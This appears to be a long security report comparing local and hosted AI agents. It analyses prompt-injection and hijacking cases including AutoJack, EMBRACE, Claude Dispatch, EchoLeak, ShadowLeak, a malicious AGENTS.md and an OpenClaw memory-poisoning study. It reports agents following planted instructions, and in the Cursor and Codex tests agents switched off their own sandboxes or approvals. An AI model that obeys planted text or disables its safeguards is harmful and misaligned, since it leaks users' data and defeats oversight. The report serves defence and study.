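| Chrome | Prompt since October 2025 | Prompt since April 2026 | As of version 147, no prompt when a page sends the whole tab to a local address |
| Firefox on desktop | Prompt for everyone since July 2026 | Prompt since August 2026 | Tests for WebTransport still disabled in version 154 |
| Safari | No prompt; blocks unencrypted requests from encrypted pages | No prompt; blocks unencrypted connections from encrypted pages | The block does not apply to pages that are themselves unencrypted |

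### What the prompt leaves to the user

Chrome and Firefox now ask the user for permission before a page can connect to programs on the same computer. ClawJacked depended on the owner not noticing the connection, and a permission request from an unknown site gives the owner a reason to leave. The prompt also protects people whose local software has flaws that nobody has found or fixed.

But users cannot refuse every time. In the draft standard's example, an employee named Alice rightly accepts the prompt because her company's login page has to contact a security app on her computer. According to ericlaw, Fidelity's login page now triggers the prompt too. The prompt lists the permission as "Access other apps and services on this device", without naming the apps or giving a reason. A customer who wants to see their savings will probably click Allow.

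That click permits more than the fraud check. In January, Chao (2026) announced in *Intent to Ship* that Chrome would split its single permission in two, one for the local network and one for the machine itself. This is an improvement because a site that needs a printer no longer gets access to local programs as well. But the second permission covers the whole machine, so if the owner allows a site to look for remote-control software, the same site can also contact the agent's gateway. Someone who later breaks into that site could contact the gateway too, if the browser has remembered the permission.

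Reviewers at W3C, the body that develops web standards, doubted that a browser prompt about local access could obtain meaningful consent, though some thought a well-designed one might. Thompson, who works on the feature for Chrome, shared that hope and said the team would monitor how often people accept or refuse. Users of Anthropic's coding agent approved almost every permission request, which is discouraging, but that agent asked constantly. Browsers ask about local access much less often, so people may read those prompts more carefully.

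The feature would probably not have stopped the token theft in CVE-2026-25253. The malicious link opened the owner's own dashboard, and Chrome doesn't restrict links that take the whole tab to a local address. The dashboard then sent the token from the owner's machine to the internet, and the restrictions apply only to traffic in the other direction. If the attacker then used a web page to connect back to the gateway, a current browser would show a prompt, but the attacker would already have the token.

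Some software shows no permission prompt. Chromium's developers say the restrictions do not work in Android WebView, which many phone apps use to display web pages. When an agent opens a malicious page itself, as in the AutoJack attack, there may be no person at the browser to refuse permission.

### Has anyone used this against an agent?

There appears to be no confirmed case of a web page taking over an agent through localhost outside a researcher's demonstration. An assessment dated March 20, 2026, in MITRE's record for ClawJacked lists exploitation as "none". For the earlier token flaw, a February 3 assessment by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, reproduced by GCVE, lists only demonstration code.

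The lack of known victims is mildly reassuring at best. Both assessments were made within days of the entries' publication, so they cannot rule out later attacks. ClawJacked would also have been hard to notice. The user saw nothing on the screen, and vulnerable versions kept no record of failed guesses from the same machine. A victim might have found an unfamiliar device or conversation in OpenClaw afterwards, but only by looking for it.

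Companies have used web pages to connect to visitors' own machines. According to FOSDEM's *Cleaning Up Local Mess*, the description of a conference talk about Firefox's new restrictions, researchers in June 2025 caught tracking scripts from Meta and the Russian company Yandex using localhost to follow millions of Android users across the web. Lumelsky adds that eBay scanned the ports of its visitors' computers. These cases show that web pages can make such connections for long periods before the public finds out, though none involved taking over an agent.

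### What an owner can expect from localhost

An agent that listens only on localhost accepts connections only from its own machine. This restriction is worth keeping because it shuts out strangers who search the internet for open ports, but websites can still try to connect through the owner's browser. To block them, the agent must require a secret that nobody can guess and reject connections from unfamiliar origins.

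In February 2026, an attacker could take control of OpenClaw if its owner had a weak password and visited one malicious page. An owner who now runs a current version with a random token, and browses with an up-to-date Chrome or Firefox, is much better protected. The attacker would need a new flaw and, in most cases, an owner who carelessly approves a browser prompt. Owners who do not update lack both the fixes and the prompts.

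Hosted agents still have the advantage here because they need no gateway on the customer's laptop. But a local agent can also work without accepting incoming connections, as Claude Code does with Remote Control. And if a hosted agent comes with a desktop program that listens on localhost, that program needs the same checks as OpenClaw's gateway.

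## When the agent opens the web page, or is driven from the web

Origin checks and browser permission prompts work best when a person opens a malicious page in an ordinary browser. Many local agents also open pages themselves, often with nobody watching, in a browser that the agent program runs on the same machine. Local services may accept this browser's requests as coming from a trusted local program, and the browser may have abilities that Chrome or Firefox would never give a website. A link in an email or a comment can be enough to send the agent to a page the owner didn't choose.

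Other local agents take instructions from a web account, so anyone who gets control of the account may be able to give orders to the machine.

### AutoJack

In June 2026, Microsoft's security researchers described an attack they named AutoJack. It targeted AutoGen Studio, a prototyping tool for the company's AutoGen framework. Developers use it to assemble agents and connect them to tools through MCP, and it listens on localhost. Microsoft found three weaknesses in its MCP connection:

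- The connection accepted WebSockets only from local origins. This keeps out a stranger's page in the developer's own browser. According to Microsoft, it does not keep out a page in an agent's browser on the same machine, because AutoGen Studio accepts whatever that browser loads as local.
- Developers could require a login for AutoGen Studio, but the login check skipped the MCP route. The design left that route to do its own check, and nobody had written one.
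- The caller could name a program for AutoGen Studio to start. This was meant for MCP servers, but AutoGen Studio would start any program, with the developer's own privileges.

To demonstrate the attack, the researchers built a small agent that summarises web pages and gave it the address of a malicious page to summarise. The agent opened the page, and code in the page connected to AutoGen Studio, which started the Calculator app. In a real attack, the user might not even have to give the agent the address, because prompt injection in something else the agent was reading could send it to the page.

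Security researchers call a program in the agent's position a confused deputy because an attacker can get it to use access that the attacker lacks.

Microsoft's account of the first weakness is not entirely convincing, because it doesn't properly explain why the connection passed the origin check. A browser normally reports the site a page came from, whoever is operating the browser, so a page from a stranger's site should have failed. The demonstration ran on a single workstation, so the test page may have passed because it had a local address. It is clearer how an agent that can run code could pass the check, since a program that isn't a browser can report any origin. Origin checks are useful against web pages, but they don't prove who is connecting.

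A random token like OpenClaw's would have stopped the page in Microsoft's demonstration. It is weaker protection against a hijacked agent that can read files, because the token is usually stored on the same disk.

AutoGen Studio's developers have fixed the source code. The MCP route now goes through the normal login, and the WebSocket connection can no longer specify which program to start.

The flawed code was in two pre-release versions on PyPI, the public index from which most Python programmers install software, but not in the stable version. The Hacker News, a security news site, downloaded the pre-releases, 0.4.3.dev1 and 0.4.3.dev2, and found the flawed MCP route in both. Microsoft's researchers searched all 55 Python files in the stable version, 0.4.2.2, and found no trace of the route. Microsoft says the code was never in a PyPI release, which is true only of the stable version.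 Its own post is also inconsistent, since one passage describes the missing login as a problem in "the released package".

The flaw probably affected few people, because the usual installation command ignores pre-releases unless the user asks for one. But anyone who had asked for one could not get a repaired package from PyPI in June and had to install the corrected source code from GitHub.

Neither Microsoft nor The Hacker News reports a real attack, and AutoGen Studio is a research prototype that few ordinary people would install. But the parts that made AutoJack possible are common. OpenClaw also combines a browser with a local gateway. The same attack should fail there, mainly because the gateway has stronger checks.

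### Browsers built into coding tools

The agent in AutoJack used a fairly standard browser, but some browsers have agents built in. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) describes attacks on several of these, ranging from spreading false information to leaking data between sites. The security firm attributes the attacks to inadequate isolation and compares them to cross-site request forgery, which web developers learned to prevent years ago.

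Agent makers have also begun to build browsers into their own programs. Constantin (2026) reported in *Claude now has its own browser* that Anthropic added one to Claude Cowork in August and turned it on by default. In coding tools, a built-in browser lets the agent preview a page it has just written or read a tab's contents.

On October 29, 2026, Forever Security published attacks on the built-in browsers of five coding tools: Cursor, GitHub Copilot, OpenAI's Codex, Microsoft's VS Code and Anthropic's Claude Desktop. It calls the pattern EMBRACE. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Eingebaute Browser in KI-Tools angreifbar* that the report is also advertising, because Forever sells monitoring for AI agents on people's computers. Cornelißen still considers the technical details well documented, and two of the tools' makers have released fixes.

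An ordinary browser treats every page as hostile. It therefore follows three rules, which Zorz (2026) lists in *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex*: a page cannot run commands on the computer, a file opened from the disk cannot read the user's other files, and only the browser decides what the address bar shows. The makers of all five tools had loosened their browsers' restrictions to make the browsers more useful to the agent, and in each tool one of the three rules failed.

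| Tool | What a malicious page could do | When Forever reported it | Status on October 30, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Get the agent to run a command, after one keypress by the user | September 10 | Fix released October 1 |
| GitHub Copilot | Display a false web address | GitHub found and fixed it first | Fix released October 13, in version 1.1.29 |
| OpenAI Codex | Read files elsewhere on the disk, if the user opened it as a local file | July 27 | No fix; OpenAI says it is working on one |
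| VS Code | Same as Codex | September 10 | No fix; Microsoft declined the report |
| Claude Desktop | Same as Codex | July 23 | Unclear; Anthropic declined Forever's report but accepted another company's |

Cursor's flaw was the closest to AutoJack. Cursor's browser let any web page put content directly into the agent's input. A page could show the developer a harmless-looking button while passing the agent a hidden instruction to install something. The agent then asked to run the install command, and the developer only had to press Enter to approve it.

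In Forever's test, Cursor's sandbox blocked the command, but the agent then switched the sandbox off and tried again, although the page contained no instruction to do so. A sandbox that the agent can switch off is a poor defence against a hijacked agent. According to Cornelißen, the attack's success depended on which model the agent was using.

The Copilot flaw was less dramatic but could have helped an attacker steal passwords. A malicious page could make the address bar show the address of GitHub's login page. Copilot gave the agent the same false address, so asking the agent whether the page was genuine would have been little help.

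The flaws in Codex, VS Code and Claude Desktop could have exposed the most data. All three involve a malicious project that a developer downloads and asks the assistant to set up. If the developer then opens one of the project's pages in the built-in browser, the page can read files outside the project and send them to the attacker. On Forever's test machine, the files included keys for logging in to servers and tokens for developer accounts. An ordinary browser restricts local pages much more tightly, so Cornelißen advises against opening unfamiliar local pages in the built-in one, even when the agent offers the link.

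Microsoft and Anthropic declined Forever's reports because their tools ask developers whether they trust a project folder before working in it. This argument is reasonable up to a point, since developers who trust a project often go on to run its code, which could usually read the same files. Gal Weizman, the Forever researcher who wrote up the findings, replied that an AI tool is unusable in an untrusted folder, so everyone clicks "Trust", and that the prompt gives "zero protection".

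"Zero" is too strong, because some people will refuse a project that looks suspicious. But Weizman is right about the larger problem, which is that someone who lets an agent work in one folder has not knowingly agreed to let a page in that folder read the whole disk. Anthropic seems to have been unsure of its position, since it accepted an equivalent report that Noma Security filed one day after Forever's.

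OpenAI never replied to Forever, although it told the news site The Register that it knew about the problem. Cornelißen found no matching fix in the release notes for VS Code 1.144.0 or Codex 0.166.0, which came out on October 28 and 29. Neither Anthropic nor the researchers say whether a fix exists for Claude Desktop.

### Claude Dispatch

The attacks on AutoGen Studio and the coding tools required the agent's browser to open the malicious page. Forever's next report, on November 4, was about a local agent that accepts commands from elsewhere.

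Claude Dispatch lets people send tasks from a phone to Claude Desktop on their own computer, which must be awake with the app open. Anthropic's *Assign tasks from anywhere in Claude Cowork* says the phone can then reach everything on the desktop through Claude, including files, connected services and apps. It also warns that a manipulated instruction could trigger actions that are hard or impossible to undo. It says users should be comfortable with what the agents "could do, not just what you intend them to do".

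Weizman reported in *ThisBash Escape* that Dispatch accepted instructions from any ordinary signed-in session on claude.ai, Anthropic's website for Claude, as well as from the phone app. The site showed no link to Dispatch, so most users would not have known this was possible.

Forever used a browser extension to exploit it. Many extensions, such as ad blockers and spell checkers, can run code on the sites their users visit. An extension that can do this on claude.ai could send instructions to Claude Desktop as if the user had typed them. The extension might be malicious from the start, or it might be a legitimate one with a security flaw or a compromised update.

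Such an extension could already read the user's conversations with Claude. Browsers normally stop extensions from running programs on the computer, but Dispatch gave them a way around that limit that didn't require a flaw in the browser.

Claude asked for approval before acting, but the requests appeared in the web page the extension controlled, so the extension could approve them. Claude was not a reliable safeguard either. It did not comply at first, but went ahead after another message in the user's name. The test ended with the Calculator app opening on the computer. Forever says the same access would have been enough to steal files, depending on Claude's permissions there.

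The browser and Claude Desktop were on the same computer in this test. According to The Hacker News' *Malicious Browser Extensions Could Use Claude Dispatch to Run Code* (2026), the researchers described an attack from one computer to another but did not demonstrate it, and they reported no real attacks. The two-computer version would be more serious because someone might use the same personal Claude account at home and on a work laptop, so a bad extension on the home computer could reach the employer's files. Forever says it has seen this setup on its customers' work computers. That is believable, since Dispatch is meant to connect devices, but Forever also sells a product that employers would want to buy in this situation.

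Anthropic has been slow to respond. Forever reported the flaw on May 14, and five days later Anthropic accepted it as valid but closed the report as a duplicate of an internal finding. The researchers say Anthropic told them on October 13 that it would retire Dispatch, aiming for the end of October. By the time that deadline passed, Dispatch was closed to new users, but some existing users could still use it, and the researchers said in early November that the flaw was still exploitable.

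On November 30, Anthropic told users by email that it would shut Dispatch down in stages from December 7 (Baba Aissa, 2026, *Anthropic tue Claude Dispatch, son agent piloté depuis le smartphone*). Anyone who still has it can turn it off sooner.

Weizman argues that retiring Dispatch does not change the underlying design, and claims that extensions can carry out the same attack through Claude Code's Remote Control and Cowork sessions. Forever has promised another article but has not published a test of either.

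The claim about Remote Control is plausible, because a signed-in account is enough to control it by default. But Remote Control works only while a session is running on the computer, and the user has to start it each time unless they have set it to connect automatically. In Cowork, according to Anthropic, a cloud session can use connected folders only while the desktop app is open, and only if the user started the session on the desktop or scheduled it as a task. Neither restriction would necessarily stop an extension from sending commands to a session that was already open.

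### Local and hosted risks in one product

Someone who steals the login to a purely hosted agent may get the conversations and any accounts the user has connected, but not access to the user's laptop. An agent that runs on the laptop and only accepts instructions typed there has no web account to steal. If the agent runs on the laptop but takes instructions through a web account, a stolen login can give the thief access to both the account and the laptop.

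Remote Control also depends on the provider's security, because its instructions pass through Anthropic's servers. An intruder with enough control of those servers could presumably send their own instructions. Nobody has demonstrated this, and it would probably be much harder than getting someone to install a bad extension.

OpenClaw's owners can create a similar dependence without using any company's agent service. An owner who sends instructions over Telegram has set the gateway to accept messages from their account. Anyone who takes over that account can send instructions as the owner, even if the gateway listens only on localhost and has a strong token.

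A remote user can also act through the home connection. Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans* explains that the built-in browser's traffic comes from the user's machine even when they steer the session from the web or a phone. A thief who steered the session through a stolen account would therefore look to a website like the owner browsing on their own computer.

### Separating the account from the machine

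A safer design would require more than a website login before allowing someone to run commands on a computer. Anthropic partly does this with Trusted Devices, an optional setting, still in beta, that covers Remote Control and Cowork's access to the user's computer. According to Anthropic, when the setting is on, each browser, phone or desktop app needs its own credential, which it can get only shortly after a full sign-in. The user's sign-in must also be no more than 18 hours old, though the user can renew it with a fingerprint, face scan or passkey.

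Trusted Devices should stop a thief who has copied a login to another computer. It would probably also stop the attack from a home computer to a work laptop, as long as the user had never enrolled the home browser. It looks much weaker against an extension in an enrolled browser, because the extension acts inside the trusted browser and may face no further check for up to 18 hours after a sign-in.

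The request for approval has to appear somewhere that extension cannot click. The desktop app could show the exact command in its own window, outside the web page. This is awkward for people using Dispatch away from their desks, but an enrolled phone could show the request and ask for a fingerprint. The confirmation would have to cover the particular action, since a fingerprint that only renewed the session would let the extension carry on afterwards. Requests would also have to be rare, or people would approve everything out of habit.

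The computer also needs limits that nobody can loosen from the web account. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork desktop architecture overview* describes a setup where code runs in a virtual machine on the user's computer with its own network restrictions, and file access is limited to folders the user has connected. If those limits hold, and only someone at the computer can change them, an attacker with the account can reach the connected folders and services but not the whole disk. Remote Control sessions can also run in a sandbox, but the user has to turn it on.

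Microsoft recommends a similar separation for browsing, with the agent running under a different identity from its developer's, such as a separate user account on the computer or a virtual machine. A separate user account protects the developer's files, but programs in both accounts may still share localhost, so AutoGen Studio would still need its login check. A virtual machine can also block access through localhost if its network settings keep it from reaching services on the host.

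## Do malicious documents do less harm to a local agent?

An attacker who uses a malicious document only needs an agent to read it, without a stolen login or access to the owner's browser. If the document's prompt injection works, private data can leak either through a tool, such as one that opens web pages or sends mail, or when the program displays the model's reply.

Data can also leak, less obviously, when a chat window displays a reply. To show a picture, the window usually has to fetch it from a web address, which can include a few words of text. A malicious document can manipulate the agent into replying with a picture whose address points to the attacker's server and includes text from the user's mailbox. The window sends that text to the attacker as soon as it tries to load the picture, and the user sees at most a broken image.

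Researchers have demonstrated both kinds of leak on hosted agents and on local ones. None of their results suggests that running an agent on its owner's machine makes it harder to steer. The differences are in what the agent can reach once it has been steered and who could notice.

### The three conditions in each place

Willison (2025) points out in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that a single tool can meet more than one of the three conditions for this kind of theft (private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out). A mailbox holds private data and takes in text from anyone who knows the address. Willison's example of a tool that met all three is GitHub's official MCP server, which could read strangers' public bug reports, read private code and publish changes.

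| Condition | Hosted agent | Local agent |
|---|---|---|
| Private data | Connected accounts, uploaded files, past chats and stored memories | The same, plus files and saved logins on the machine unless a sandbox blocks them |
| Untrusted content | Emails, shared documents, web pages | The same, plus whatever is already on the disk, such as old downloads |
| A way out | The provider's browser, connected services, pictures in the chat window | Any command or tool that can use the internet, connected services, pictures in the chat window |

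Running the model on the laptop changes nothing in this table. An owner can avoid the combination, for example by having an agent sort family photos in one folder with no internet access, but few people install an agent for such a limited task.

Willison lists 14 earlier leaks of this kind in AI products, from ChatGPT in April 2023 to ChatGPT Operator in February 2025. The companies fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route by which data leaked, but they did not stop the model from following planted instructions. Willison warns that companies cannot protect users who themselves combine tools from different sources. This probably affects owners of local agents more, since assembling their own tools is much of the appeal, but people can also connect outside tools to a hosted agent.

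### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot is a hosted assistant that answers questions using an employee's email, files and chats. In January 2025, the security company Aim Security found that a single email could make Copilot leak this material without the employee clicking on anything, and named the attack EchoLeak. When the employee later asked Copilot an ordinary work question, it could retrieve the attacker's email along with genuine documents and write an answer containing the kind of picture described above. The attack could potentially expose any mail or files the employee could read, because Copilot could read them too.

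*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes three defenses Microsoft had given Copilot against such attacks: a filter for prompt injection, a rule that removed outside links from its answers, and a browser policy that limited where pictures could come from. Aim's email got past all three. The browser policy failed because it allowed a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch content from other sites on request.

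Aim reported the flaw privately, and Microsoft finished fixing it on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install. The public learned of EchoLeak on June 11, and Microsoft knew of no attacks on customers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) lists two severity scores for it, a critical 9.3 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database.

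In EchoLeak, researchers demonstrated that prompt injection could take data from an AI system in commercial use. The attack was important because it needed no mistake by the victim and worked against a company that had built several defences. Reddy and Gujral call it the first known case of somebody weaponising prompt injection in this way, which is too strong, because it was a demonstration and Willison's list contains similar ones from two years earlier.

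### ShadowLeak and ZombieAgent in ChatGPT

In EchoLeak, the employee's own app loaded the picture. A few months later, the security company Radware found an attack on ChatGPT that involved nothing on the user's side. It targeted Deep Research, a feature that reads sources for up to half an hour and then writes a report. If a user had connected it to Gmail, a planted email could make it look up personal details in other emails and send them to an outside server.

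In the demonstration, the attack stole an employee's name and address. Radware demonstrated it only with Gmail, but says the same approach would work with other sources that users can connect, including Google Drive, Outlook calendars, Microsoft Teams and GitHub. Radware named the flaw ShadowLeak and reported it on June 18, 2025. OpenAI fixed it in early August and acknowledged it on September 3.

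Radware's *ShadowLeak* emphasizes that the data left from OpenAI's servers. Deep Research opened the attacker's address in its own browser there, so the request never passed through the user's computer or an employer's network. Security software in either place could not inspect it, and nothing appeared on the user's screen.

OpenAI stopped ChatGPT from altering web addresses because an earlier attack had used this to attach stolen text to them. The Radware researcher Zvika Babo then found a way around this rule, an attack called ZombieAgent, and reported it on September 26. OpenAI fixed it 81 days later, on December 16. Radware published the attack on January 8, 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data*.

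Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes an attack that could reach data from Gmail, Outlook, Google Drive and GitHub, as well as the user's chat history and the memories ChatGPT stores about them. A file that the user shared with ChatGPT could also plant instructions in those memories. ChatGPT would then leak data in later conversations too, including ones unrelated to the file. Babo also used stored memories to alter a user's medical history, so that ChatGPT gave misleading medical advice.

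Other hosted agents have had similar leaks since. Willison (2026), in *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, describes a flaw in another Microsoft agent, which could email its user without approval. Those emails could contain external images, and opening an email could leak links that let an attacker download files from the user's OneDrive. Microsoft had fixed EchoLeak a year earlier, but the new product had another way to leak data through images.

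### Files taken through Claude Cowork

In January 2026, Anthropic released Claude Cowork as a research preview that ran code in a virtual machine on the user's computer. Two days later, PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* showed how a malicious document could make Cowork send an attacker files from a folder the user had connected.

In the demonstration, a user connects a folder of confidential property papers and gives Cowork a Word document found online. The document contains instructions that the user cannot see. Without asking for approval, Cowork follows them and uploads a loan estimate, with financial figures and partial social security numbers, to the attacker's account.

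The virtual machine blocked connections to almost every outside address, but Anthropic had made an exception for its own developer service, where the attacker had an account. EchoLeak had used a similar gap, sending data out through a Microsoft service that Microsoft's browser policy allowed.

PromptArmor demonstrated the main attack on Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models. In a test with a different document, the larger Opus 4.5 also leaked customer records through the same gap. Anthropic acknowledged the risk and began updating the virtual machine, as Apostol (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection*.

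The flaw existed in Claude's hosted chat service before it appeared in Cowork, the local product. The security researcher Johann Rehberger had already found it there, and PromptArmor says Anthropic acknowledged his report without fixing the problem. Data could leave by the same route in both products, but Cowork had access to folders on the user's disk.

Much worse could happen on a laptop than this. The demonstration took a file from a folder the user had connected, and PromptArmor did not report any access to the rest of the disk.

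### The flaw in Ollama's chat window

Running a model locally may not keep a user's data at home. PromptArmor's *Unpatched Ollama Vulnerabilities* describes what could happen if a user asked Ollama's desktop app about a web page or file containing a planted instruction. Because the app rendered web code in the model's reply, an attacker could cover the entire window with a fake page asking for a password. The fake page remained after the user quit and reopened the app.

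PromptArmor also found ways to take data without the user clicking anything, through the web search tool, pictures and other web content in the reply. In its example, the data came from documents the user had been working on with the model. People who choose a local model probably do so for documents like these.

The company reported the flaws on December 18, 2025, and followed up four times. It published them on May 28, 2026, after 161 days without a reply. In a later list of flaws, the company dated the case to June.

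This attack reached less than the Cowork attack because the Ollama app in the demonstration was mainly a chat program, with no mailbox access or ability to run commands. An attacker who obtained a password through the fake page could still use it to try to get into other accounts.

### An instruction file in the Downloads folder

The attacks described so far were demonstrations, but in October 2026 Forever Security reported a malicious file on a customer's computer. Somebody had started a coding agent in the Downloads folder, which held a file named AGENTS.md. That file contained an instruction to install function-color, a package already known to contain malware. The agent tried to install it, and Forever's monitoring software stopped the attempt before any code ran.

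Coding agents look for files with this name when they start. Developers use these files to tell an agent how to work on a project, so the agent is supposed to follow them, unlike instructions in an email. Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* concludes that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, because the agents worked as intended in an untrustworthy folder.

A web page can save a file to the Downloads folder without a click and can choose its name and contents. Operating systems guard against downloaded programs, but not against ordinary text files. At about half of Forever's customers, somebody runs a coding agent in that folder. This doesn't mean that half of all employees do so, and Forever's customers, who buy monitoring for AI agents, probably use more agents than most companies.

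Forever recreated the attack in a virtual machine. KIberblick's *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten* (2026) reports the results:

- Codex followed the original malicious file in more than 90% of attempts. It added an entry to its settings for the whole computer, so later sessions in other folders would load it too. When the sandbox blocked the installation, Codex started a second process with the sandbox and approvals switched off.
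- Claude Code, tested with a file that Forever wrote, changed a setting in about half of attempts. From then on, it sent its requests and the user's access token to a server Forever controlled. Forever used the token successfully on the real service. In about a fifth of attempts, it also got code to run in the same session.

Claude Code normally asks for approval before making that change, and often refuses to make it at all. Someone who approves everything automatically gives up the protection of being asked.

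Forever found the file on a real machine and showed that a website could put one there, but nobody knows how this particular file arrived, so its claim that websites are already planting such files is a plausible guess. The file is still better evidence of a real attacker than anything on record about EchoLeak or ShadowLeak, since neither flaw has any known victims.

A purely hosted agent would have been safe from this version of the attack because it doesn't start work in a folder full of the user's old downloads. It could presumably still encounter a malicious instruction file in someone else's code project, but the damage would begin on the provider's temporary machine.

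### Who could see the data leave

Forever's monitoring software could stop the installation because the agent was running on the customer's machine. Similar software on a ShadowLeak victim's laptop would have detected nothing. This is the strongest advantage of local agents in this group of cases.

The advantage is also fragile. An ordinary household has no software that checks what an AI agent installs, and the malicious package was easy to recognise because researchers had already exposed it. Network monitoring would have been less likely to catch the Cowork attack, which sent the files to Anthropic, because a computer running Claude contacts Anthropic all day and one more upload would hardly stand out.

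Providers can see traffic that their customers can't, and a provider that noticed one attack could block it for everyone. But outside researchers reported EchoLeak, ShadowLeak and ZombieAgent, so these cases don't show that providers were catching such leaks themselves. Users of hosted agents have to rely on monitoring they can't inspect.

### Sorting PromptArmor's 20 flaws

PromptArmor argued that the model's location doesn't matter, and listed 20 flaws it had found in AI products. Sorting those flaws by what each one exposed can also help us judge whether it matters where the agent runs.

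| What the flaw exposed | Number | Products or makers |
|---|---|---|
| Data in a cloud account or web service | 12 | OpenAI (three flaws), Atlassian, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Notion, Ramp, Slack, Superhuman, Writer.com, Zoom |
| The user's own device | 5 | Anthropic's Cowork, GitHub, IBM, OpenAI, Snowflake (which also exposed cloud data) |
| Hard to place | 3 | Ollama (documents given to a desktop app), Google (a developer's workspace), Anthropic (financial models) |

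The attacks in the device cases were generally worse than those in the cloud cases. In four of the five device cases, all except Cowork, the attacker could run malware on the victim's computer. For the 12 cloud cases, PromptArmor describes the theft of emails, meeting transcripts, private messages and spreadsheets. Data theft can be disastrous, but malware can also record passwords, stay inactive for weeks and spread to other programs.

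All four malware cases involved a failure in the step where a person approves the agent's actions, while seven of the 12 cloud cases involved the display of the model's output, usually a picture. A provider can fix its display once for all its customers, but approval prompts are harder to fix because they also depend on the person reading them.

We can't infer from the table which kind of agent leaks more often. PromptArmor chose these 20 flaws from what it says are hundreds, and its monitoring business leads it to cloud products. OpenClaw isn't on the list. Even if all three unclear cases counted as device flaws, the resulting 12-to-8 split would still mostly reflect where the firm had looked.

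### Poisoned memory in OpenClaw

The most detailed experiment on a local agent examines what happens after an attacker has changed the files the agent keeps between sessions. Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent, Their Asset*, installed OpenClaw on a Mac Mini and connected it to a real Gmail account and to the payment service Stripe in test mode. They sent it instructions over Telegram, as an owner might.

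They wrote 12 scenarios, each with a harmful result they could check from outside the agent. Six involved leaks, such as emailing a passport scan or medical notes to a stranger. The other six involved actions that are hard to undo, such as refunding all recent customers or permanently deleting emails.

In each attack, the researchers first tampered with the agent's stored state and then sent a request meant to trigger the harmful action, usually in a separate session. They put false facts in its memory, changed its profile of the owner or its own rules, or gave it malicious add-ons. In one scenario, they added a false note that the owner regularly issued refunds. When a later message asked for the usual refunds, the agent sent them without checking. Without the note, it had asked for confirmation.

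The team ran 88 cases on each of four models, 76 with planted material and 12 without, and repeated the whole set five times. They counted an attack as successful only if the agent acted without asking, and treated any refusal, question or delay as a successful defence.

| What the researchers planted | Average | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
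| Nothing | 24.6% | 10.0% | 25.0% | 36.7% | 26.7% |
| Changed profile or rules | 64.3% | 33.1% | 63.1% | 75.4% | 85.4% |
| Malicious add-ons | 68.3% | 55.4% | 57.7% | 71.5% | 88.5% |
| False memories | 74.4% | 44.2% | 80.8% | 83.3% | 89.2% |

Attacks on Opus 4.6 failed most often, but planted material still made them at least three times as likely to succeed. The models also accepted most of the false memories. Even Opus 4.6 stored 75% of those meant to last beyond one conversation, and the other three models stored nearly all.

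These figures show how much harm can follow once OpenClaw has been tampered with, not how likely a malicious email is to take it over. The researchers planted the false memories and profile changes by messaging the agent directly, and they installed the add-ons themselves. A real attacker would need a document, a stolen account or a careless owner to make those changes.

The researchers also tried telling OpenClaw to show its owner any lasting change to its memory or rules and wait for approval. The share of malicious changes that went through fell from 87% to 5%, but the share of legitimate changes fell from 100% to 13% or less, depending on the model. Wang and colleagues conclude that this protection effectively stops the agent from learning. That seems too pessimistic, because the agent was supposed to wait, and many of the legitimate changes that didn't go through probably needed only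 the owner's approval. The main drawback is another series of approval requests, which people may stop reading.

The study covers one agent program and no hosted agent, so it can't show that local agents are worse. Wang and colleagues expect the same weakness in any agent that keeps and updates such files. ZombieAgent supports this expectation for memory, since Babo had already planted lasting instructions in ChatGPT's memory on OpenAI's servers. The code in malicious add-ons, however, can run without the model ever reading it, and on a laptop without a sandbox it runs with the owner's access to the machine.

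### How often models follow planted instructions

Help Net Security's *Hidden instructions in README files can make AI agents leak data* (2026) reports on tests with README files, the introductory notes that come with most software projects. Agents using models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google followed direct instructions hidden in these files about 84% of the time. The rate was about 91% when the instruction was two links away from the main file. Fifteen people who reviewed the files missed the hidden instructions.

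In June 2026, the security company Tenet planted instructions in fake bug reports. It sent them through Sentry, a service that collects error messages from software, and waited for developers to ask their agents to fix the errors. The Next Web's *Agentjacking* reports an 85% success rate across Claude Code, Cursor and Codex.

Newer models have not ended the problem. *AI Agents Like Claude Code, GPT-5.5 Can Be Hijacked* (Cyber Security News, August 2026) described an attack by AI Now Institute researchers on Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. The researchers hid instructions in the documentation and code of a software library. When Claude Code or Codex checked the library for security problems with automatic approval on, the agent ran the attacker's program. AI companies have since released stronger models, which may well resist such attacks better.

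| Test | Where the agents ran | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| ShadowLeak, final version | OpenAI's servers | 100% |
| Downloads folder, Codex | Virtual machine standing in for a user's computer | Over 90% |
| Fake bug reports | Developers' computers and cloud systems | 85% |
| Downloads folder, Claude Code | Virtual machine standing in for a user's computer | About 50% for the changed setting; about 20% for running code in the same session |

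This table is a poor basis for ranking the two kinds of agent because the tests used different models and tasks and defined success differently. Researchers also tend to revise an attack until it works. ChatGPT blocked Radware's first attempts, and the 100% figure applies only to Radware's final version.

Real attackers can revise their attacks too, which is why Willison dismisses products that promise to catch 95% of them. If each malicious email had an independent 5% chance of getting through, someone who sent 50 would have a 92% chance of getting at least one through. Attempts aren't independent, because a filter that stops one email will probably stop its near copies, but sending email costs so little that attackers can try many versions.

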